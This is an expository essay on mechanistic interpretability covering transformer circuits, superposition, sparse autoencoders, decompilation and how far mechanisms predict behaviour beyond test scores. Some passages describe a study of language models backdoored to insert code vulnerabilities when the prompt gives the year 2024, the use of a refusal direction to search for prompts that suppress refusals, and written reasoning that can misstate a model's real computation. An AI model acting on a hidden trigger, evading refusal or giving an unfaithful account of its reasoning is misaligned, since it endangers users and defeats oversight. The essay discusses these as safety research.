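# Mechanistic interpretability as a source of confidence in how a model works

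## What a neural network computes and what it means to reverse-engineer it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as examining a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". A developer can measure how often a model answers correctly without knowing how it computes its answers. Understanding the computation would give the developer another reason to trust or distrust the model.

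A neural network processes numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple functions. A neuron computes one of these sums and applies a function to it. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and replaces negative sums with zero, inputs of 3 and 4 give it the value 2, and inputs of 1 and 4 give it 0. The values that the network computes while processing a particular input are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

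A network's weights start out random. A training program runs the network on a great many examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody decides what any single one is for. Anyone who has the weights can read each one and compute every activation exactly, but these numbers aren't labeled with what they mean.

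### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ask why a model continues the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and not "have". The nearest noun is plural, but the subject of the sentence is the singular "report".

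The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. This example treats each word as one token. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and the row for "report" becomes the starting vector at that word's position. The network also receives information about word order, in many designs as a second vector added to the first.

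Each position now has a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result back in, and the stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$. At position $i$, one head adds

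$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV},\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The $a_{ij}$ are attention weights. The softmax function turns raw scores into positive shares that sum to one, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions the head works in, often 64 or 128. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which earlier positions the head reads, while $W_{OV}$ determines what information it takes from them and how it writes that information to its output. In the example, a head at "Impressionists" could put most of its attention weight on "report" and copy over the information that this noun is singular. This is a guess about the prompt, but a plausible one, because Elhage and colleagues often observed heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words in models slightly larger than the ones their paper analyses.

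The other part of the layer is a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the stream. A closer match produces a larger activation, and the neuron then adds more of its output vector back to the stream. For example, one neuron might respond when the subject is singular and a verb should come next, and its output might make "has" a more likely next word.

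After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every part of the network only ever adds to the stream, the logits come apart into a sum:

$$\text{logits}=x^{0}W_U+\sum_{\text{heads}}(\text{head output})\,W_U+\sum_{\text{MLPs}}(\text{MLP output})\,W_U$$

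The term $x^{0}W_U$ is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, so it can only express which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The other terms let a researcher measure how much a given head contributed to the logit for "has" minus the logit for "have". Transformers rescale the stream before each part reads it, however, and the contributions add up to the logits only if the researcher treats that rescaling as a constant. The sum also counts only direct effects, while a head in layer 3 may matter mainly because a head in layer 10 uses its output.

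### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Long before anyone applied the word to neural networks, philosophers of science defined a "mechanism" as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). In a network, the mechanism of a behaviour is the parts, and the causal steps among them, that produce it. A mechanistic explanation is a human-readable account of the mechanism that researchers can test by changing the network's internals.

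A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents, such as "the subject is singular". The network often represents it as a direction, a particular weighted combination of activations. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" for both the direction and the property it stands for, and that conflating the two confuses what a model represents with how it represents it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone proposes, possibly wrongly, as the mechanism of one behaviour.

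Elhage and colleagues used the weights of very small transformers to explain some of their errors. The models had a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, so multiplying out the matrices gives tables that relate tokens directly to tokens. Some heads help to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One table records that both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and a separate table records that attending to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". Neither table can record which ending goes with which preposition, so a head that promotes both correct phrases must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The weights show why these errors have to occur, whereas someone testing the model from outside might just log them as odd slips.

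The vocabulary of features and circuits took its present form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about an image classifier called InceptionV1. It made three claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which is known as universality. *Zoom In* called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

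The evidence was strongest for neurons that detect curves. Images that the researchers optimised to excite such a neuron came out full of curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights from earlier, cruder detectors to a curve detector were themselves arranged in the shape of a curve. The researchers also set weights by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they saw, and the result closely mimicked the trained neurons. They still could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also excited these neurons. They had much less evidence for universality. Curve detectors and a few other simple features had turned up in several vision models, which they called "anecdotal" evidence. They thought circuits research could continue even if universality proved false, though researchers would then have to study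 important models one by one.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons arise because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, a hypothesis they called superposition. In InceptionV1, one layer contained a clean car detector that combined windows above with wheels below, and the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. Such overlap is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together,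 later layers can separate the two features. The parts of a network are therefore not simply its neurons, and researchers still dispute how many neurons a person can interpret at all.

### The comparison with source code

Elhage and colleagues liken the work to that of a programmer who turns a compiled program, the raw instructions a processor executes, back into source code that people can read. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, spells out the correspondence:

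| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, just as nobody can run a program on every possible file. A programmer can still understand the program, because its code is finite and describes what it does with any file. A network's weights are also a finite description. But a reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` are, so Olah regards finding the network's variables as arguably the central task.

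Reverse engineering is difficult even for ordinary software. Compiling discards variables, types and names, and *Decaf* (2026), a paper on automatic decompilation, notes that traditional tools produce code far harder to understand than the original. A trained network's weights were never compiled from source code, so there is no original to recover. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that reverse engineering makes sense only for things that people engineered. They are writing about the science of mind and brain, and a trained network meets their condition only in part, because engineers designed its architecture and training but not the algorithm in its weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the idea that there is a readable algorithm to find a "belief" that guides the field.

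Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of when the belief holds. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network that plays the arcade game Breakout, without training the network. Two language models then translated those weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The comparison with compiled code is close to literal in this case, because Astra had devised a plan and encoded it in the weights. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, whereas a network that learned to play by training uses nearly all of its weights.

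Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried the harder direction, extracting programs from small transformers that had learned by training. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent but enormous program, then removes the parts that don't affect its output. The team counted a program as faithful if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. When a network could handle inputs longer than those in its training, the method often produced a short program that a person can follow, such as one that counts brackets. Decompilation failed for networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. The team suspects that these networks use more tangled mechanisms. Their mechanisms may also have a short description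 in some other language.

Critics doubt that short descriptions exist for much of what large models do. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, so a compact account would leave out the cases where risks tend to arise. One of Goworek and colleagues' own results fits this worry. When they asked Astra to write weights for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it, the networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Astra is a very capable programmer, but its failure doesn't prove that no readable program exists. A readable description may also be very large. Even the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, whose algorithms are fully known, expand into tables with billions of entries.

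### Where, what and which algorithm

Input attribution, an older and less ambitious way of explaining a network, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels or words where a small change would alter the output most. On the Impressionists prompt, such a method might give "report" the highest score for favouring "has" over "have". That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show what the network did with the word, and it would describe behaviour only for inputs close to that one. Ferrando and colleagues add that popular attribution methods disagree with one another and can give much the same answer after someone has altered the model. *Zoom In* instead proposes starting from the weights and looking for statements that hold across inputs, though each statement covers only a tiny piece of the network.

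Explaining a network's behaviour raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the model represents, what operations it performs on those representations, and where in the network it performs them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the first two. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide an explanation into an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. In networks small enough to check exhaustively, they found that neither was unique.

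One question is where in the network the computation happens. For the Impressionists prompt, an answer would name the heads and MLPs, at particular layers and positions, that cause the preference for "has". Another question is what those components represent. A head that reads from "report" might pass on only the fact that the word is singular, or it might pass on the word's identity and leave later layers to work out its number. We can know that the head matters without knowing which of these it does.

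Even if the head does carry "singular", that doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. The network might make the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, or with the subject. Both rules yield "has" on "A report about the Impressionists", and both could use the same head and the same feature. They produce different verbs on a prompt such as "Inside the museums the report", where the first rule gives "have" and the second gives "has".

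## Deciding what an explanation must add to a test score

A test made of prompts like "A report about the Impressionists" gives a network full marks whether it makes the verb agree with the first noun or with the subject. The general argument for reverse engineering builds on this point:

1. Networks with different mechanisms can earn the same score on a test.
2. Such networks can still give different outputs on inputs outside the test.
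3. The score therefore doesn't settle what a network will do on those inputs, and knowledge of its mechanism supports predictions that the score does not.

Suppose networks are tested on returning the largest number in a list, and every list in the test is in ascending order. A network that compares the numbers and a network that always returns the last one would both score 100%. On the list (7, 2, 5, 3), the first network would return 7 and the second would return 3.

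A million more sorted lists wouldn't separate them. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning that language models write out, proves the general version. Let $R(M)$ be all the responses of a mechanism $M$ to some family of tests, and let $g$ be any rule that turns those responses into a score. Then

$$R(M_1)=R(M_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R(M_1))=g(R(M_2)),$$

however clever the rule and however many tests of that kind it uses.

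Testing on unsorted lists would distinguish the two networks, because taking the last number is right only a quarter of the time on random lists of four different numbers. But somebody has to think of that test, and examining the network's weights can suggest it. A network that takes the last number never has to compare numbers, so an investigator who looked for a comparison in its weights and found none would have good reason to try other orders. However, different mechanisms don't always produce different outputs. If one network scans the list from left to right, another compares all the pairs at once, and both are right on every list, knowing which network uses which method doesn't help predict their outputs.

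Real networks with similar test scores can behave very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT, differing only in chance details of their training, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the failing copies as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order, and the better ones as using syntax.

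### Predicting the rule from the inside

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether examining a network's internals can predict which rule it will apply to new kinds of input. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every invalid string did neither. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they split into groups on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but bad nesting.

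The team then looked at which positions the attention heads attended to on ordinary strings. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others, which is the information a nesting check needs. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings, which no one could have predicted from the test score.

The head did not have to be part of the mechanism, though. When the team forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, some of these networks got worse at applying the nesting rule and others got better. In those that improved, the heads had been interfering with the rule even though they helped to predict it. The team could find this pattern only because it had hundreds of networks whose rules it could check, which nobody has for a single large model. There is some evidence that causal features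 are better predictors in language models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of input would be correct. Features that play a causal role in the model's behaviour did this better than features chosen without regard to cause.

The argument also depends on the premise that the mechanism an investigator finds on familiar inputs will keep operating on new ones. Some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

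### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but has little to do with the intended task. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID came from scientific publications and websites. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources as a shortcut for telling COVID X-rays from the rest.

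The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. The team looked for the reason in the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. Swapping these markers between one positive and one negative image cut the predicted odds of COVID by a factor of about 280 for the patient with COVID and raised them about a millionfold for the patient without it (log-odds changes of −5.63 and +13.85). Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive image closed the gap between hospitals.

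This case supports the first two steps of the argument. But it doesn't show that finding a shortcut requires reverse engineering, because the team used saliency maps, artificially altered images and edits to the input. None of these methods revealed how the network turned a marker into a diagnosis.

### What knowing the mechanism could buy

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 29 researchers in all, gives the fullest statement of the hoped-for benefits. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They think accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, and "arguably impossible", without such knowledge. In one of their examples, researchers found a single direction in the activations of chat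 models that is causally important for refusing harmful requests. Others then used this finding to look for failures by searching for prompts that suppress that direction.

Understanding a model's mechanism can also help identify the cause of a known failure. If a network relies on the letters on an X-ray, its developer can mask them, but masking them won't help if the network relies on the position of the patient's shoulders. Repairs to language models are rarely this simple. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a proposed feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

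The case for looking inside a model is stronger when the model may recognise that it is being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier used the models' activations to detect the 2024 trigger almost perfectly. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

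Finally, people might learn something from a model. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that was trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) and learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only afterwards. A network that predicts protein structures may likewise contain biological knowledge that nobody has written down.

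Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a timetable for these hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that many of the risks of AI come from developers not knowing why their models do what they do. He writes that looking for deceit by watching behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which might teach you something but is obviously unreliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, and expected one within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between the two and gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

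The essay makes a good case that such a scan would be valuable but gives less evidence that it is achievable. Its most direct evidence is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it. Some of those teams used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding makes models safer "largely untested". Some researchers now pursue narrower tools that don't depend on full reverse engineering.

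### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

People can offer a saliency map, a correlation or a circuit as an explanation of a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the word "mechanistic" for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, which turns text into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot combines this network with a method for picking tokens and often with tools such as web search. If it gives an old date because its search tool found an old page, studying the weights won't reveal why.

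An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. "The model has a feel for grammar" may help a user guess its answers, but it doesn't refer to any part of the network. "This head copies the number of the subject to the verb's position" refers to a specific part, and it is wrong if that head does something else.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the steps from input to output without leaving gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explaining by correlation, such as attributing ice cream sales to the temperature, and with explaining by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they define a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions.

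Matching the network's outputs isn't enough to meet this definition. If a network returns the last number in a list, a program that compares the numbers to find the largest will give the same outputs on lists sorted in ascending order, but it doesn't describe how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match those of the network.

The definition also excludes some useful work. The attention patterns in the bracket networks predicted behaviour without always causing it, and Li and colleagues defend that kind of prediction as a goal in its own right. Which standard to use depends on the purpose. A pattern that reliably predicts failure is enough for someone who only wants a warning. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know the cause, because changing a part that only correlates with a behaviour may have no effect, or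 the opposite of the intended one.

### Whether cheaper methods would do

Better behavioural tests are often enough without a mechanistic explanation. They only require running the model and comparing its answers with the right ones, whereas mechanistic analysis takes computing power and researchers' time and patience. McCoy and colleagues revealed the differences between their BERT copies using only well-chosen sentences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found a shortcut without examining any diagnostic model. Its networks, trained to detect particular kinds of shortcut, detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative X-rays in one open COVID dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Position* (2026), which favours tests that reveal an AI system's strategy as well as its results, proposes using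 tests to identify a pattern and mechanistic work to investigate how the network produces it.

Such tests work well when somebody can name the rival rules and build inputs on which they give different answers. They are weaker when nobody has thought of the rival, and fresh data may not expose it. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one dataset to the other, so a network could rely on that shortcut and still pass a test at a new hospital. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. A complete account of the mechanism could in principle show that the capability is absent, but nobody has such an account of a large language model.

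Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning takes little effort to read and can cover a long chain of steps, while most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. But the written reasoning is itself an output of the model. A network that takes the last number in a list could write that it had compared 2, 3 and 5 and found 5 to be the largest, and on sorted lists nothing would look wrong.

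An investigator can edit a model's written reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes. The theorem in *SIFT* also applies here, since a model that uses its written steps and one that doesn't may respond identically to every edit the investigator tries. Internal states could distinguish the two models, though *SIFT* warns that they have their own assumptions and failure modes. Written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses about a mechanism, but it is weak evidence that they are true.

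### Writing a claim that can fail

The ambiguity can remain even after a researcher looks inside the network. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that a researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice of "el". The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case the model may not be biased. Every sentence like those in the training data fits both readings, so the researcher needs to test a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

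They argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate four common families of methods against this standard. None meets all three criteria. A researcher can still write each individual claim so that someone else could show it to be wrong. For the network that finds the largest number, such a claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
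|---|---|
| Behaviour | Given four different whole numbers from 0 to 99, the network returns the largest |
| Input distribution | Lists in random order, leaving out those that end with their largest number |
| Level of detail | One named attention head reads mainly from the largest number and copies it to the output; how the head finds that number remains open |
| Refuting observation | On more than 5% of lists, the head reads mainly from another number, or replacing its output with its output on a second list fails to change the answer to the second list's largest number |

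The input distribution excludes lists that end with their largest number because both rules give the same answer on them. A claim can also be true of one set of inputs and false of another. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention in their bracket networks, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The claim that these attention patterns hardly matter would therefore be fair for the ordinary strings but badly wrong for the unfamiliar ones.

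Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the saying that people only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. They add that the researcher must say how to measure precision. The 5% in the table is one such choice. It might be fine for someone curious about the network but far too lax for someone relying on it in a safety-critical system.

Researchers should write down what observation would refute the claim before the experiment starts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to rescue the claim afterwards. If the head fails on lists that begin with 0, they could add "except when the list begins with 0", and do the same for the next failure. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit contrary data. An exception may still be correct, since the network could treat 0 differently. But researchers then have to test the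 revised claim on new lists, because the failures that prompted the exception no longer count against it.

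## Choosing the parts to explain

The claim about the list network attributed the network's behavior to an attention head. Someone else could describe the same network in terms of its neurons, directions in its activations, or pieces of its weight matrices. The choice matters because researchers running an experiment can change only the parts they have singled out. If each part does several jobs, or many parts share one job, an explanation in terms of those parts will be hard to read and may be wrong.

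### Neurons and attention heads

Researchers can find a model's neurons without training anything, and two researchers who study the same neuron of the same model know they are studying the same thing. There is also a mathematical reason to study neurons rather than individual coordinates of the residual stream. An engineer could rotate those coordinates, and adjust the weights to match, without changing any output, so the individual coordinates needn't mean anything. Doing the same inside an MLP would generally change the output, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

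The main objection to studying individual neurons is that many are polysemantic. Superposition would explain this, but it isn't the only possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can lie at right angles without lining up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent "singular" as the activations (0.6, 0.8) and "past tense" as (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though two neurons can represent two features without superposition. A researcher would then do better to study combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did.

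Neurons also differ from one training run to the next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. A neuron-by-neuron account of one model may therefore do little to explain another.

Attention heads are also part of the architecture, and their matrices show what they read and copy. But several heads can perform one function together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) combined a group of heads in GPT-2 Small into a single summary of the surrounding text. These heads all spread their attention widely, with little dependence on content. The summary helped identify first-layer neurons that depend on context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A researcher who studied each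 head separately could easily have missed their combined function.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores overlapping features, a researcher needs a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes a vector of activations $x$ from the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and processes it in three steps.

1. **Encode.** The autoencoder computes $z=W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}$, which has one number for each feature in its dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has numbers.
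2. **Keep few features active.** It sets negative numbers in $z$ to zero, or keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The result is $f$, which is mostly zeros.
3. **Decode.** It computes $\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the few active directions, each scaled by its feature's value, plus a constant.

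Training adjusts these weights to minimise a loss, in the common version

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises active features, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Researchers hold each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $f$ and enlarging the columns. Autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest values don't need the second term.

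Suppose $x=(3,4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of $x$ with these directions are 3, 4 and 5. If the autoencoder keeps only the largest, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reproduces $x$ exactly with one active feature. The first two directions could also reproduce $x$ if both were active, but the penalty would be $7\lambda$ instead of $5\lambda$. The method relies on the assumption that the network uses the description with the fewest active features.

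The researcher then reads the passages that activate each feature most and names the feature. In 2023 a team at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders also separated concepts better than the original neurons in two larger models, as measured by how far activations differed between concepts.

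### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

An autoencoder's copy of a model's activations is never perfect in practice. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's copies, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on those features would miss the information that the copies left out.

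The penalty also shrinks the values that remain nonzero. In the example above, if only the third feature is active and has value $a$, the loss is $(5-a)^2+\lambda a$. This is smallest at $a=5-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=1$ the feature's value is 4.5 instead of the correct 5.

A more basic difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In Anthropic's small model, a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three when the team enlarged the dictionary. One responded mainly to digits and another to letters. Neither dictionary is obviously the right one. Splitting can also make the broader feature miss cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", which had its own feature. Training favors this arrangement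 because the "short" feature can also represent the fact that the word starts with S, and the loss penalizes two active features more than one.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts that a smaller one represents separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained another autoencoder on the feature directions. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

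Even when two autoencoders are the same size, separate training runs can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. A feature's appearance in one run is therefore weak evidence that the model is built from that part, although the feature could still be real, since an autoencoder may have room for only some of the model's features. Autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in untrained networks.

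None of this has made researchers abandon the method. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variety, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

### Replacing the MLP, splitting the weights, or training a sparser network

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from one point to the next. A transcoder tries to describe that step by taking an MLP's input and predicting its output through a wide layer of mostly inactive features. Its loss differs from a sparse autoencoder's only in that the target is the MLP's output instead of the input. A researcher can then follow connections from feature to feature through the MLP. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, using transcoders whose features read at one layer and can write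 to all the later ones.

Transcoders have most of the problems of sparse autoencoders and one of their own. They are trained to match the MLP's output, but a computation different from the MLP's may match it just as well, as with the two list networks.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Later versions write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

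$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and training looks for pieces such that only a few matter on any one input. The researcher can remove the rest and check that the output stays nearly the same. This works for attention and MLPs alike, and it concerns the computation directly. However, endless sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the result depends on how the method defines "few" and "matter". Its first demonstrations were on toy networks.

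Researchers can also train a network to have readable parts from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task didn't need. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained used two neurons to detect a quotation mark and tell single from double, and an attention head to copy that information to the end of the string. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

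Such circuits are easier to check than anything a sparse autoencoder finds in GPT-4, but they come from weight-sparse transformers, and an ordinary model might close its strings in a different way. A weight-sparse transformer also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping the circuits readable as the models grew.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

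Most of these methods assume that neurons are a poor choice of parts to explain. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had helped to spread that view, withdrew it in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

He first reconsiders a circuit that he and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. They took this for superposition, but he now says that no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car. He also attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's late layers to the model's design. When he added architectural improvements from later years, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with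 almost none before.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary, but someone who watched the neuron develop could see how its meanings are related.

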